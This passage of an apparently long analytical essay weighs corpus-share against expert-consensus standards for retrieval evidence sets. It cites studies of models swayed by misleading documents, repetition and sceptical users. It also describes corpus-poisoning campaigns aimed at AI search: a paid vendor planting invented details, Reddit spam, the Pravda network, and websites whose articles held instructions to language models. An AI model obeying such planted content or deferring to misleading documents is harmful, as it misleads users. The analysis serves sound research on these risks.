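The accurate document helped a little, because the model already answered most of the questions correctly without it. The inaccurate document lowered accuracy much more than the accurate one raised it. On the general health questions, accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so the model's answers were mostly following the document's conclusion. Five other models, including GPT-5, showed the same pattern. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell less on the COVID-19 questions because developers had trained models to resist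 misinformation about the pandemic.

The researchers also used documents that a language model had written to argue for the wrong answer. With the most persuasive kind, GPT-4.1 was right only 4.4% of the time on general health questions. They then combined these documents with accurate ones. The next table shows the results for general health questions whose wording already leaned towards the right answer:

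| Documents supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One accurate | 97.4% |
| Eight accurate, two misleading | 100% |
| One accurate, one misleading | 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order |
| Two accurate, eight misleading | 4.35% |
| One misleading | 1.7% |

When given one accurate document and one misleading one, the model was right less than half as often as it was with no documents, though it did much better than with the misleading document alone. Two misleading documents in a set of ten did no measurable harm.

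The results for the mixed sets of ten documents should be read with some caution. The larger group always came first, so the experiment changed order and proportion together, although order made little difference in the pairs. There were also few questions, and 4.35% looks like one correct answer out of 23.

Of these combinations, the pairs come close to a stance quota, but a real quota would have more documents, some of them neutral, and would usually draw on human-written pages, which were less persuasive. With the same helpful wording, GPT-4.1 was right 50.9% of the time when given one inaccurate human-written page and 1.7% of the time when given one of the most persuasive machine-written kind. An ordinary quota would therefore probably do less damage than the pairs did.

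Neither Amirshahi and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, nor Triedman and Shmatikov tested a stance quota on settled questions. Such a test would be easy to design. It could apply the two-two-one rule to health questions like these and compare the accuracy of the answers with that of answers based on a plain relevance ranking.

The effect of a quota would probably depend on what the ranking returned. In another experiment, Amirshahi and colleagues pooled all their documents and let an ordinary reranker choose ten passages for each question. Misleading machine-written documents made up about 77% of the general-health pool and about 94% of the passages the reranker chose. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 17.3%, even with the helpful wording. Guaranteeing each side two slots might have improved on that by adding accurate documents. If most of the top results had been accurate, the same quota could have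 replaced some of them with misleading ones.

### Sceptical users

The user's words can also push a model away from a settled answer. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether models give falsely balanced answers when a user expresses doubt about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. The study used three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Cheon varied each question so that the user was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and measured how often the replies used phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two comparable sides.

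On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled when the user was strongly sceptical, Qwen's rose moderately and Mistral's barely changed. Phrases that suggested two comparable sides did not become more common. Counting phrases is a crude measure, but a separate model that compared pairs of Llama's replies also rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time.

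In one worrying exception, Llama's rebuttal became weaker when a sceptical user repeated a myth about vaccines, although its rebuttals of climate myths had become stronger. Over five rounds of growing pressure, Llama stated the facts of climate change less firmly but corrected myths about it more firmly.

Cheon varied only the user's message and supplied no retrieved documents. A model that keeps its answer when a user doubts it might still change that answer when given two documents that make the same case with figures and references.

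User framing had a larger effect in the health study. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when the wording leaned towards the right answer, and 66.7% when it leaned towards the wrong one. One accurate document raised the second figure to 93.0%. On COVID-19 questions, accuracy was 90.8% with either wording. A plausible explanation is that models learn the consensus on prominent topics thoroughly in training and are easier to sway on obscure ones.

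In a working system, the user's wording affects the search as well as the reply. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, ran 1,180 conversations in which about 15 successive questions supported or challenged a position, with a new web search each time. GPT-4o mini changed its stance about nine times per conversation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about twice. Models tended to change stance more often in conversations where they kept citing the same sources (a correlation of 0.43). Ratnakar and Raghavendra conclude that a narrow range of sources makes models defer to the question. The correlation can't establish that, because the models differed both in how often they repeated sources and in how often they changed stance. The design also does not separate the effect of a new question from that of the new pages it retrieved.

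### Do models count documents or weigh them?

A model that weighs evidence well should rely more on the documents' quality and independence than on how many support each side. Several experiments from 2026 directly tested whether models do this, with mixed results.

Some models respond to the number of separate items they receive, even when the text is identical. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words from one document as either one record or four. In four small open models, splitting the text raised the probability of an answer on that document's side by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four separate sources into one record reduced those sources' influence by 9 to 32 points. The effect persisted when the researchers matched the length and layout of the two versions.

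Some models treat each retrieved passage as one unit of support, whatever it contains. A system that cuts documents into passages could therefore give a long report more weight than a short one, because the long report might fill four slots and the short one only one. The same behavior may partly explain why giving each stance an equal number of slots produces balanced answers.

Liu and colleagues also describe two studies of repetition. Naphade (2026) found that several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct arguments. Ross and colleagues (2026) found that duplicates and paraphrases barely improved the accuracy of answers, while more varied documents improved it considerably.

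Repetition can even override a model's preference for reliable sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government source against social media in three ways:

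- Two social media users each had their own copy of the same table. All 13 models now favoured social media, and the probabilities moved by an average of 34 percentage points.
- One social media user's table appeared twice. The models again favoured social media, with an average shift of 30 points, although there was no additional source.
- Two social media users shared a single table. The models continued to favour the government source, and the average shift was only 6 points.

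The models were therefore reacting mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped but usually did not restore the original preference. Extra training worked better. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, it cut the effect of repetition on Gemma 3 4B from 33 points to 7 when a government source conflicted with social media.

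In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios and found that newer and larger models can do better. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight, no better than a coin toss. A sensible reader would side with the first source, whatever it reported. If the sources swapped track records, that reader would switch sides every time, a change of 100 percentage points.

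| Model | Recognised the source with the better record | Change in answers when the records swapped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All six models could identify the more reliable source when asked about reliability, but only some used that information when deciding which report to believe. Testing whether a model can tell a strong source from a weak one therefore doesn't show whether the difference will affect its answers.

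The scenarios also separated repetition from independent confirmation. For Qwen3.5 27B, repeating a report changed the answers by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by about 6. When the second speaker instead reported their own observation, the answers changed by nearly 59 points. Independent confirmation changed the answers by 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. These results look very different from those of the tables experiment, perhaps because the scenarios spelled out where each report came from, which retrieved web pages seldom do.

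The newer models did not do better on every measure. When the same kind of evidence was arranged differently, independence changed GPT-6 Sol's answers by less than one point. The quality of the current evidence had a modest effect on every model, at most about 15 points. Quality here meant whether a record fully identified the thing it described, which is far simpler to judge than the design of a clinical trial. The order of the reports, which should not matter, changed Qwen3.5 27B's answers by about 44 points and GPT-6 Sol's by almost nothing.

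Zhang and colleagues then tried to get three Qwen models to use information they could already recognise. Repeating the facts about each source just before the question raised the effect of track records from 1 point to about 26 in Qwen3.5 27B, and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6 27B. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised both to about 65. If this carries over to retrieval, a weight statement may work better when it includes instructions for using the information. This may not work for every model, since the effect in the smaller Qwen3.5 9B stayed below one point whatever the researchers added.

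## Should the set mirror the corpus?

Under the corpus-share standard, nobody has to weigh the evidence before choosing the documents. If 70% of the relevant documents support a claim, about seven documents in a set of ten should support it, whether or not the claim is true.

### Counting without judging truth

People who disagree about whether a claim is true can often agree on how many documents support it. Mirroring the corpus therefore appeals to a company whose search product handles millions of questions, because the company does not have to rule on any of them.

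Outsiders can also check the result. An auditor who has the corpus and the labelling rules can label a random sample of documents and compare each label's share with its share in the evidence sets. If a label's true share is 70%, a sample of 400 documents will estimate it to within about 4.5 percentage points 95% of the time. Statistical parity, which Draws and colleagues adapted for search results, turns a similar comparison into a score. The consensus-share standard is harder to audit because somebody first has to decide who the experts are and find out what they think.

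The standard also suits people who want to know what has been written about a subject. A reader studying how newspapers treated a strike, for example, needs a set that reflects the coverage, including its errors.

### Ranking is not sampling

A plain relevance ranking does not reproduce each side's share of the corpus. A random sample gives every relevant document the same chance of selection, but a ranking takes only the highest-scoring documents, and a side that is small in the corpus can be large among those. Suppose 700 documents support a claim and 300 oppose it. The opposing documents more often focus on the exact question, so 10% of them score above the cut-off, compared with 2% of the supporting ones. The top of the ranking then holds 30 opposing documents and 14 supporting ones, which raises the opposing share from 30% to 68%.

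Similarly, in the reranking experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, accurate pages made up 13% of the general-health pool but only about 5% of the passages in the top ten. This is an extreme case, because other researchers had designed the machine-written misleading documents to rank well.

Commercial search engines also differ from one another far more than random samples of one web would. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) put 651 questions about American home internet services to three engines every day for 90 days. Internet providers' own websites received 64% of ChatGPT's citations and 17% of Gemini's. ChatGPT wrote new search queries for each answer, sometimes adding brands from its training, and mostly cited the top results. Among pages from the same website, the results of ChatGPT's searches explained 32% of the variation in citations, while properties of the pages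 themselves, such as length and headings, explained 2.8%.

A search platform's ownership may also affect which sources it cites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared the sources that ten AI search platforms cited for the same questions in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's sites, 13.7 times those sites' share on the other platforms.

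The wording of the query also skews the results. In *Examining bias perpetuation in academic search engines*, Kacperski, Bielig and colleagues (2023) searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for the "risks" and the "benefits" of six things, including coffee, vaccines and cryptocurrency. They scored each abstract in the top ten as +1 if it confirmed only benefits, −1 if it confirmed only risks, and 0 otherwise. Searching for benefits generally produced higher scores, with an estimated effect of 0.60 for vaccines on Google Scholar and 0.87 for cryptocurrency on Semantic Scholar. In one exception, a Semantic Scholar search for the risks of COVID-19 vaccines returned more abstracts about benefits than a search for the benefits did (an effect of −0.33). Kacperski and colleagues suggest that the engine may rank pages higher for containing the word "risks" even when they conclude that the risks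 are low.

They did not test a neutral query, because they could not settle on what would count as one. A RAG designer has the same difficulty, and a carefully neutral question from the user does not solve it if the model rewrites the question before searching.

*Beliefs and Biases in Web Search*, a Microsoft paper from 2013, found that a web search engine strongly favoured one answer to yes-no health questions, usually the positive one, regardless of the truth. More than half of the top answers to such questions were wrong at the time. Search engines have since worked on the credibility of their health results, so the figure is weak evidence about today's engines. *Content Bias in Online Health Search*, from 2014, examined the index of stored pages as a possible cause of the bias, along with the ranking and the query. A better method of sampling the index would reproduce any slant in it.

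A designer who wants the evidence set to match the corpus has to estimate each view's share from a broad random sample, then divide the slots in proportion. Drawing ten documents at random is not enough, because if two views split the corpus 70–30, the draw will contain exactly seven documents from one and three from the other only about 27% of the time.

### Copies and independent origins

Even an accurate count of documents can be a poor measure of evidence, because many documents may depend on one source. Suppose a search finds 100 relevant documents, of which 70 support a claim and 30 oppose it, but 24 of the 30 are reprints of a single news agency story or posts that summarise it. The opposing side then has seven independent sources: the story and the six other documents. If the supporting side has no copies, counting independent sources instead of documents changes the split from 70–30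 to 70–7.

Suppose someone also checks the supporting side and finds that 50 of its 70 documents describe the same study. Those 50 count as one origin, and the other 20 bring the total to 21, so the split is now 21 to 7.

| What is counted | For | Against | Share against | Exact split of ten slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 70 | 30 | 30% | 7 and 3 |
| Origins, if only the opposing side has copies | 70 | 7 | 9% | 9.1 and 0.9 |
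| Origins, if both sides have copies | 21 | 7 | 25% | 7.5 and 2.5 |

If both sides have copies, the raw count of 30% is closer to the correct 25% than the 9% that results from removing copies from one side only. A designer who corrects only the side that looks suspicious can therefore do more harm than one who corrects neither. This can easily happen by accident, because software that looks for identical text would catch 24 reprints of an agency story but miss 50 articles that each describe the same study in their own words.

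Most related documents are neither pure copies nor fully independent. A reporter may start from a press release and then telephone two other scientists. Statisticians have a standard formula for this situation. If every pair of documents in a group of n has correlation ρ, from 0 for unrelated documents to 1 for copies, the group carries as much information about an average as this number of independent documents:

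effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 24 documents are equivalent to 24 ÷ 5.6, or about four, independent documents. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two. Nobody knows the right correlation for a set of web pages, but the formula shows that even a low correlation can reduce a large set to the equivalent of a few independent documents.

Counting origins still gives a large trial the same weight as an opinion column. Counting a systematic review that pools 40 trials as one origin underrates it, but counting the review and all its trials would count the same patients twice.

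Repetition probably affects AI search at more than one stage. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) analysed 160,860 citation records and found that the number of sources something appeared in was among the more important predictors in its models. This is only an association, since things may appear in many sources because they matter. But it is consistent with what Schuster and colleagues found one stage later, where two copies of a social media table were enough to outweigh a government source.

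### Missing research and busy dissenters

Removing copies cannot restore research that never reached the corpus. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive or striking results to be published more often than others. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of a treatment and half of them favour it. If journals publish 90% of the favourable trials and 30% of the rest, the literature holds 45 favourable trials and 15 unfavourable ones. Favourable trials then make up 75% of the published trials, up from 50% of all those run, although every published trial is genuine and independent.

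A retrieval system that mirrored this literature perfectly would overstate the treatment's benefits. The propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation has much the same effect, but here it can happen without anyone intending it. Searching the corpus harder won't reveal the 40 missing trials, but searching a registry that lists trials before they begin might, if the system has access to one.

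A count of stances also misses much of the support for settled findings, because specialists stop arguing for them. A paper about the effect of warming on wheat takes the warming for granted, and a program that labels stance may well call it neutral. People who reject a finding still have good reason to address it directly. If 900 papers assume a finding, ten defend it and ten attack it, a count of explicit stances shows an even split.

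The best figures on how visible dissenters can become are about climate change. In *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists in their data. They used about 100,000 media articles, from blogs and small online outlets as well as newspapers. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the scientists, who appeared in 17,530. In 30 selected mainstream outlets, the two groups were almost level, with 2,482 articles for the contrarians and 2,463 for the scientists.

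Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people. Petersen and colleagues therefore also compared the 224 contrarians who had published at least one paper on climate change with the 224 most-cited scientists. For these smaller groups, the apparent balance depends heavily on which corpus one searches:

| Corpus | Contrarians | Scientists | Contrarians' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
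| All media articles | 16,670 | 15,896 | 51% |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | 42% |
| Research papers on climate change | 3,367 | 12,665 | 21% |

A system that allocated slots in proportion to these totals would give the contrarians five of ten slots with the first corpus, four with the second and two with the third. The scientists' papers had also received 7.6 times as many citations as the contrarians'.

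None of these percentages measures stance. In an *Addendum* (2020), Petersen and colleagues explain that they counted mentions of names regardless of context, so an article that ridiculed a contrarian added to that person's visibility. An article that named people from both groups counted for both. The groups were also equal in size, although the 224 scientists represent a much larger field and the contrarian list was meant to be fairly complete. Even the 21% is therefore far above the contrarians' share of all climate research.

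Language and access determine what enters a corpus. *Online information of vaccines* (2019) builds on earlier work in which searches for "vaccines autism" returned very different pages across countries and languages. The platforms that Liu and colleagues tested drew on largely separate sources. About half of the questions were in Chinese and half in English, yet 96% of the sites Qwen cited had Chinese titles, compared with 24% of those ChatGPT cited.

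Paywalls probably skew the corpus as well, since press releases are free and the journal articles they describe often aren't. A system that can't open an article may hold only its abstract or other people's accounts of it. Chen and Koudas had a related problem when downloading the pages that the engines had cited. Their crawler, which obeyed websites' rules for automated visitors, got usable text from only 63% of the addresses.

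### Publishing to change the count

A standard based on counting also gives people a reason to publish more. An industry called generative engine optimisation (GEO) now sells visibility in AI answers. Liu and colleagues tested what ordinary publishing can achieve by inventing a concept, posting articles about it on sites that AI search platforms often cite, and asking ten platforms about it every day. Within a week, eight of the ten had cited the articles.

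They then paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research technique. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour the AI platform Doubao had cited one and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

In the 70–30 example, making the two sides look equal would take 40 more opposing documents. At the vendor's price, four orders would supply 52 posts for $56. If the system counted every document separately, 40 of these posts would bring the split to 70–70 and give the opposing side two more of the ten slots. If it counted origins instead, and the original 100 documents were independent, the same campaign would move the split only to 70–31.

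Publishing more articles seems to increase citations, though less than proportionally. When Liu and colleagues posted articles about invented topics on the Chinese site Sohu, the number of citations across the platforms rose from 24 with one article to 128 with 20. Each topic had a different number of articles, so the rise may partly reflect the topics. Placement also mattered a great deal, as 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations in a week.

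Answers about widely discussed subjects are harder to influence. Once a platform had begun citing the posts, 62.9% of its answers about the invented concept cited them, compared with 18.8% for a widely covered question of opinion. Details planted in the posts appeared in 32.2% of answers about the concept and 3.5% of answers to the opinion question. The topics also differed in other ways, but the pattern makes sense because 40 new pages make little difference among 40,000. Answers about obscure medical claims and new products are probably easier to influence than answers about climate change or gun control.

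People already try this outside experiments. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that companies selling peptides had spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence AI answers. Reddit was a sensible target because it was the most-cited site on two of the platforms Liu and colleagues studied.

State-sponsored and political campaigns work on a larger scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about training a multilingual model, summarises investigations of the pro-Russian Pravda network, which ran more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach language models more than human readers. In an audit of ten chatbots, about a third of the responses repeated the network's false narratives. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined an AI-driven influence campaign spread over 84 websites. On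 50 of them, published articles still contained instructions to the language model. A program that treated each website as an independent source would count this one campaign as 84 sources.

Machine-written pages are also multiplying for purely commercial reasons. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reported that monthly advertising requests from low-quality AI-generated pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. These figures measure advertising traffic, so the number of pages may have grown faster or slower.

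Search companies can try to keep such material out. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) explains why the policies are hard to enforce at the source. Filtering also weakens the main argument for the corpus-share standard, because somebody has to decide which documents should count, and that decision is harder to audit than a tally. The decision does not require judging truth, however, since a filter can remove a coordinated campaign for being coordinated, whatever its message.

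### When the corpus is the right target

The set should mirror the corpus when the question is about the documents themselves. For example, a historian may ask how newspapers covered a strike, a ministry may ask what people wrote in response to a consultation, and a company may ask what its customers complain about. For the company, the complaints are the whole population of interest, so expert opinion and equal shares are irrelevant. If 70% of the complaints concern late delivery, a summary based on a 5–5 set would mislead the company.

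Whether copies should count depends on what the person wants to know. In a survey of news coverage, removing 24 reprints of one report would understate how many newspapers carried it. In a ministry's public consultation, 5,000 identical letters show that a campaign recruited many people, but they contain only one argument, so the ministry needs to count both the letters and the distinct arguments.

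A set chosen this way needs a weight statement, so that readers don't mistake its split for a division among experts. For the example with copies on both sides, the statement could read: "Of 100 relevant articles in this collection, 70 support the claim and 30 oppose it. The 70 come from 21 independent sources and the 30 from 7. These figures describe what has been published and do not measure the strength of the evidence." The statement should also include the collection's name and languages, the search terms, and the number of neutral documents left out of the count.

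The date belongs there too, because a search index can differ from the current web. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles on the invented concept after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing them on day 15.

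## Should the set follow expert consensus?

Counting documents gives the most weight to whoever publishes most. The consensus-share standard relies instead on experts who have read the documents and can discount copies, press releases and badly run studies. It is hard to find out how those experts divide, because nobody has polled them on most of the questions that people type into a search box. Where a figure exists, it can depend heavily on the method used to produce it.

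### Surveys and standing panels

The most direct way to measure expert consensus is to ask the experts. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, a survey of earth scientists. They invited 10,257 people, and 3,146 replied. One question was whether human activity is a significant factor in changing average global temperatures. Of everyone who replied, 82% said yes. Among climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 75 of 77, or 97%, said yes. Among economic geologists, who study deposits such as metal ores, 47% did.

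If everyone who did not say yes counts as holding the other position, this survey supports splitting ten slots 8–2, 10–0 or 5–5, depending on whom the designer considers an expert. Most people would choose the climatologists, since the question is about their subject, but there were only 77 of them. Even if they were a random sample of such climatologists, the true share who would say yes could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%, and at 91% the other position would get a slot. More than two thirds of the people invited never replied, which adds uncertainty that this range does not include.

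In a standing panel, the same experts answer many questions. Koehler took his percentages from the University of Chicago business school's panel of leading American economists. Members can answer "uncertain" and can rate their own confidence, so the results show more than a yes-or-no vote would. A panel can also respond quickly to a new question. However, the organisers choose the members, few members will specialise in any particular topic, and a 2% dissent on a panel of 50 is one person.

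### Counting papers

Researchers can also read what experts publish. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, examined the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched the topics "global climate change" or "global warming". By their ratings, 3,896 abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 78 rejected it, 40 expressed uncertainty about the cause and 7,930 took no position. The well-known figure of 97% leaves out the abstracts with no position. The same data give very different percentages with other denominators:

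| Method | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements among all abstracts | 3,896 ÷ 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Endorsements among abstracts that took a position or expressed uncertainty | 3,896 ÷ 4,014 | 97.1% |
| All abstracts except rejections | 11,866 ÷ 11,944 | 99.3% |

Quoting 32.6% as the level of agreement counts papers that state no position as doubtful, although many of them take human-caused warming for granted. Quoting 99.3% counts them as agreeing, which is also a guess. The historian Naomi Oreskes faced the same ambiguity in 2004, when she examined 928 abstracts. Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* gives her result as 75% support, but none of the abstracts rejected human-caused warming, so one could also report it as no dissent.

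Lynas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, used the generous denominator. They drew a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate-related papers published since 2012. They excluded 282 that were not about climate and found four sceptical papers among the remaining 2,718, which gives 99.85% agreement. Calculated the same way, the earlier study's figure is 99.3% rather than 97%, so part of the apparent rise comes from the change of method. The share of sceptical papers did fall, from about 0.65% to 0.15%, though the two teams searched for papers differently. To check whether their sample had missed dissenters, Lynas and colleagues also searched with keywords typical of sceptical papers, and found 28.

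The people who rate the abstracts can also make mistakes. In *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), the economist Richard Tol objected that Cook and colleagues had not tested for systematic differences between raters or explained how they kept the raters independent. The complaint was fair, because the raters were volunteers from a website that rebuts climate scepticism, and pairs of them initially disagreed on about a third of the endorsement ratings.

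The best reply comes from the second phase of the study, in which authors rated 2,142 of their own papers. They classed only 35.5% as taking no position, presumably because a full paper contains more than its abstract. Of the rest, they classed 97.2% as endorsing the consensus. Only about 14% of the authors contacted took part, but a divided field would produce 97% only if the response were very lopsided. Tol disputed the method more than the conclusion, and wrote that clearing up these issues would establish the paper as "our best estimate of the consensus".

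A paper count also gives more weight to prolific scientists, and it counts an abstract from 1991 as much as one from 2011, even if the 1991 author has since changed position.

### Assessment bodies

The IPCC recruits hundreds of scientists to read the research and write down what it supports, rather than counting experts or papers. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts. For each main finding, the scientists rate the evidence (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement (low, medium or high), and combine the two into a level of confidence. Where they can, they also give a probability, such as "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%.

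An expert assessment can produce findings that a vote could not. The IPCC's 2021 report concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4.0°C in the long run. A survey asking whether humans cause warming would provide no information about that range.

Assessments are slow, however, and each covers only research published before its cut-off date. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they can influence the wording. Authors who must agree on a text may also settle on cautious statements and say too little about unlikely but severe outcomes.

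It makes more sense to include an expert assessment in the evidence set than to convert its probabilities directly into shares of documents. If a claim is 90% likely to be true, it doesn't follow that nine documents in ten should support it. One passage from the assessment can convey what hundreds of papers show and how sure its authors are.

### One large trial against ten small ones

Suppose ten trials of a drug, with 40 patients each, all find that the recovery rate is 10 percentage points higher with the drug, and one trial with 10,000 patients finds no difference. If the ten slots in the evidence set were divided by number of studies, the trials favouring the drug would get nine of them.

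Statisticians who combine trials weight each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, a measure of how far chance could move the result. If half the patients get the drug and about half recover, the variance of the difference in recovery rates is 1 divided by the number of patients. Each trial's weight is therefore simply its number of patients:

combined effect = (10 trials × 40 patients × 10 points + 10,000 patients × 0 points) ÷ 10,400 patients = 0.4 points

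The margin of error is about 1.9 points either way, so the combined evidence is consistent with no effect. The large trial has 96% of the weight, although it is one of eleven studies.

The ten small trials could all have been run honestly. With only 20 patients in each group, a useless drug will appear to raise recovery by 10 percentage points or more about 32% of the time. If researchers ran 32 such trials and journals published only the ten most favourable, the published literature would look much like this.

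The formula assumes that every trial is sound and measures the same effect. A large sample does not correct a flawed design. For example, a comparison of 10,000 people who chose to take a drug with 10,000 who did not could give a precise but wrong answer if the people who chose it were already healthier.

Experts who have read all eleven trials would probably side with the large one, so a survey of them would come closer to the weight of evidence than a count of papers would. This is the main argument for using expert consensus as a proxy. But a survey can also exaggerate the strength of the evidence. If ten experts each think there is a 60% chance that a drug works, all ten will say yes when a survey asks whether it probably works. The 10–0 result looks like certainty, although each expert sees a 40% chance that the drug doesn't work.

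### Wikipedia's "due weight"

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have applied a version of this standard for more than twenty years. The site's neutrality policy requires an article to cover the significant views published in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, which editors call due weight. The policy rules out weighting views by how many Wikipedia editors or members of the public hold them, so the article on evolution would not give half its length to doubts about evolution even if half the people in a country shared them.

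Unlike the consensus-share standard, due weight relies on sources rather than surveys of experts, so it is practical on the many questions for which no survey exists. If a view is mainstream, an editor should be able to point to textbooks that contain it. Due weight is closer to the corpus-share standard, applied after editors have removed unreliable sources. For medical articles, Wikipedia's guidelines also favour systematic reviews and statements from major medical bodies over single studies, which guards against counting ten small trials as ten votes.

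A retrieval designer could copy this by filtering the candidate pool for reliable sources, then dividing the slots among the remaining views in proportion to how common each is. Most of the difficult judgement would be in deciding which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors argue about reliability in public, as they did before deciding in 2017 that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable, and anyone can read the arguments and try to reopen the question. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its list of trusted sites private.

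Wikipedia can also cover the views of very small minorities in separate articles. Its article on the Earth doesn't weigh the case that the planet is flat, but another article covers belief in a flat Earth. An evidence set has no separate place for such views, so a strictly proportional set leaves them out.

### How much is agreement worth?

Agreement among experts is impressive partly because so many people seem unlikely to make the same mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when this is true. If 101 experts each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and they reach their views independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all took their view from the same textbook, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. If they belonged to five schools of thought of about equal size, and the members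 of each school always voted together, the figure would be 68%.

Experts are never fully independent of one another. They attend the same conferences, read the same journals and may depend on the same funders. Readers cannot tell from 97% agreement in a survey how many separate lines of evidence support it.

But a shared source is a weakness only if the source is poor. If 97% of doctors believe a drug is useless because they have all read the same trial of 10,000 patients, their agreement is still well founded. It matters more whether different methods lead to the same conclusion. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores can go wrong in different ways, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among a hundred people who have studied only the thermometers.

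Dissenters have sometimes been right. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which he proposed in 1912, until evidence from the sea floor convinced them in the 1960s. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, when doctors usually blamed stress and acid. An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. A retrieval system that strictly followed expert opinion in 1988 would have left out the evidence that a bacterium causes ulcers.

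People remember these cases because the dissenters won, and far fewer remember the dissenters who lost. Suppose that 5 in every 100 positions with 3% support are correct. A system that gave each one half the slots on its question would help on five questions and mislead on 95. Wegener and Marshall persuaded their colleagues with evidence, which suggests that a better remedy is to look for strong new evidence on any side. For example, a designer could include a large recent trial even if most experts have not yet responded to it.

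On other questions there is no consensus to follow. Koehler's economists, for example, were divided almost evenly over the minimum wage. The standard still works in such cases, because an evenly divided profession produces a fairly even set, but it fails when no expert has studied the question. A designer should not treat the lack of a survey as evidence that experts disagree.

Another problem is that a consensus figure describes the period in which someone collected it. Cook and colleagues' figure, published in 2013, covers papers going back to 1991. This hardly matters for climate change, since agreement has only grown, but in a fast-moving field a three-year-old survey could be badly out of date.

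Somebody also has to decide who counts as an expert, and that choice can determine the result, as it did with the economic geologists. The designer can at least calculate the split under a narrow and a broad definition. The dispute over definitions matters in practice only if the two give noticeably different numbers of slots, in which case users should know which definition the system applied.

### When the CDC changed its vaccine page

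A designer can avoid the work of measuring consensus by telling the system to prefer official websites, such as those of health ministries and science agencies, on the assumption that they summarise what experts think. In the United States, that assumption has recently failed on two of the subjects where experts agree most strongly.

For years the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, told readers that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November 2025 it replaced that text. In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because, it argues, research has not ruled out a link with the vaccines given to infants.

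Much of the new text reports genuine findings. The CDC quotes four reviews, from 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021, which found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. But "insufficient" in these reviews means that the reviewers found few usable studies of one type of vaccine, not that they suspected a link. The CDC presents this lack of direct studies as a reason to doubt a broader conclusion that also draws on research into other vaccines, vaccine ingredients and the causes of autism. As Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation pointed out to CNN, no study could completely satisfy the agency's test, because science can't prove that one thing never causes another.

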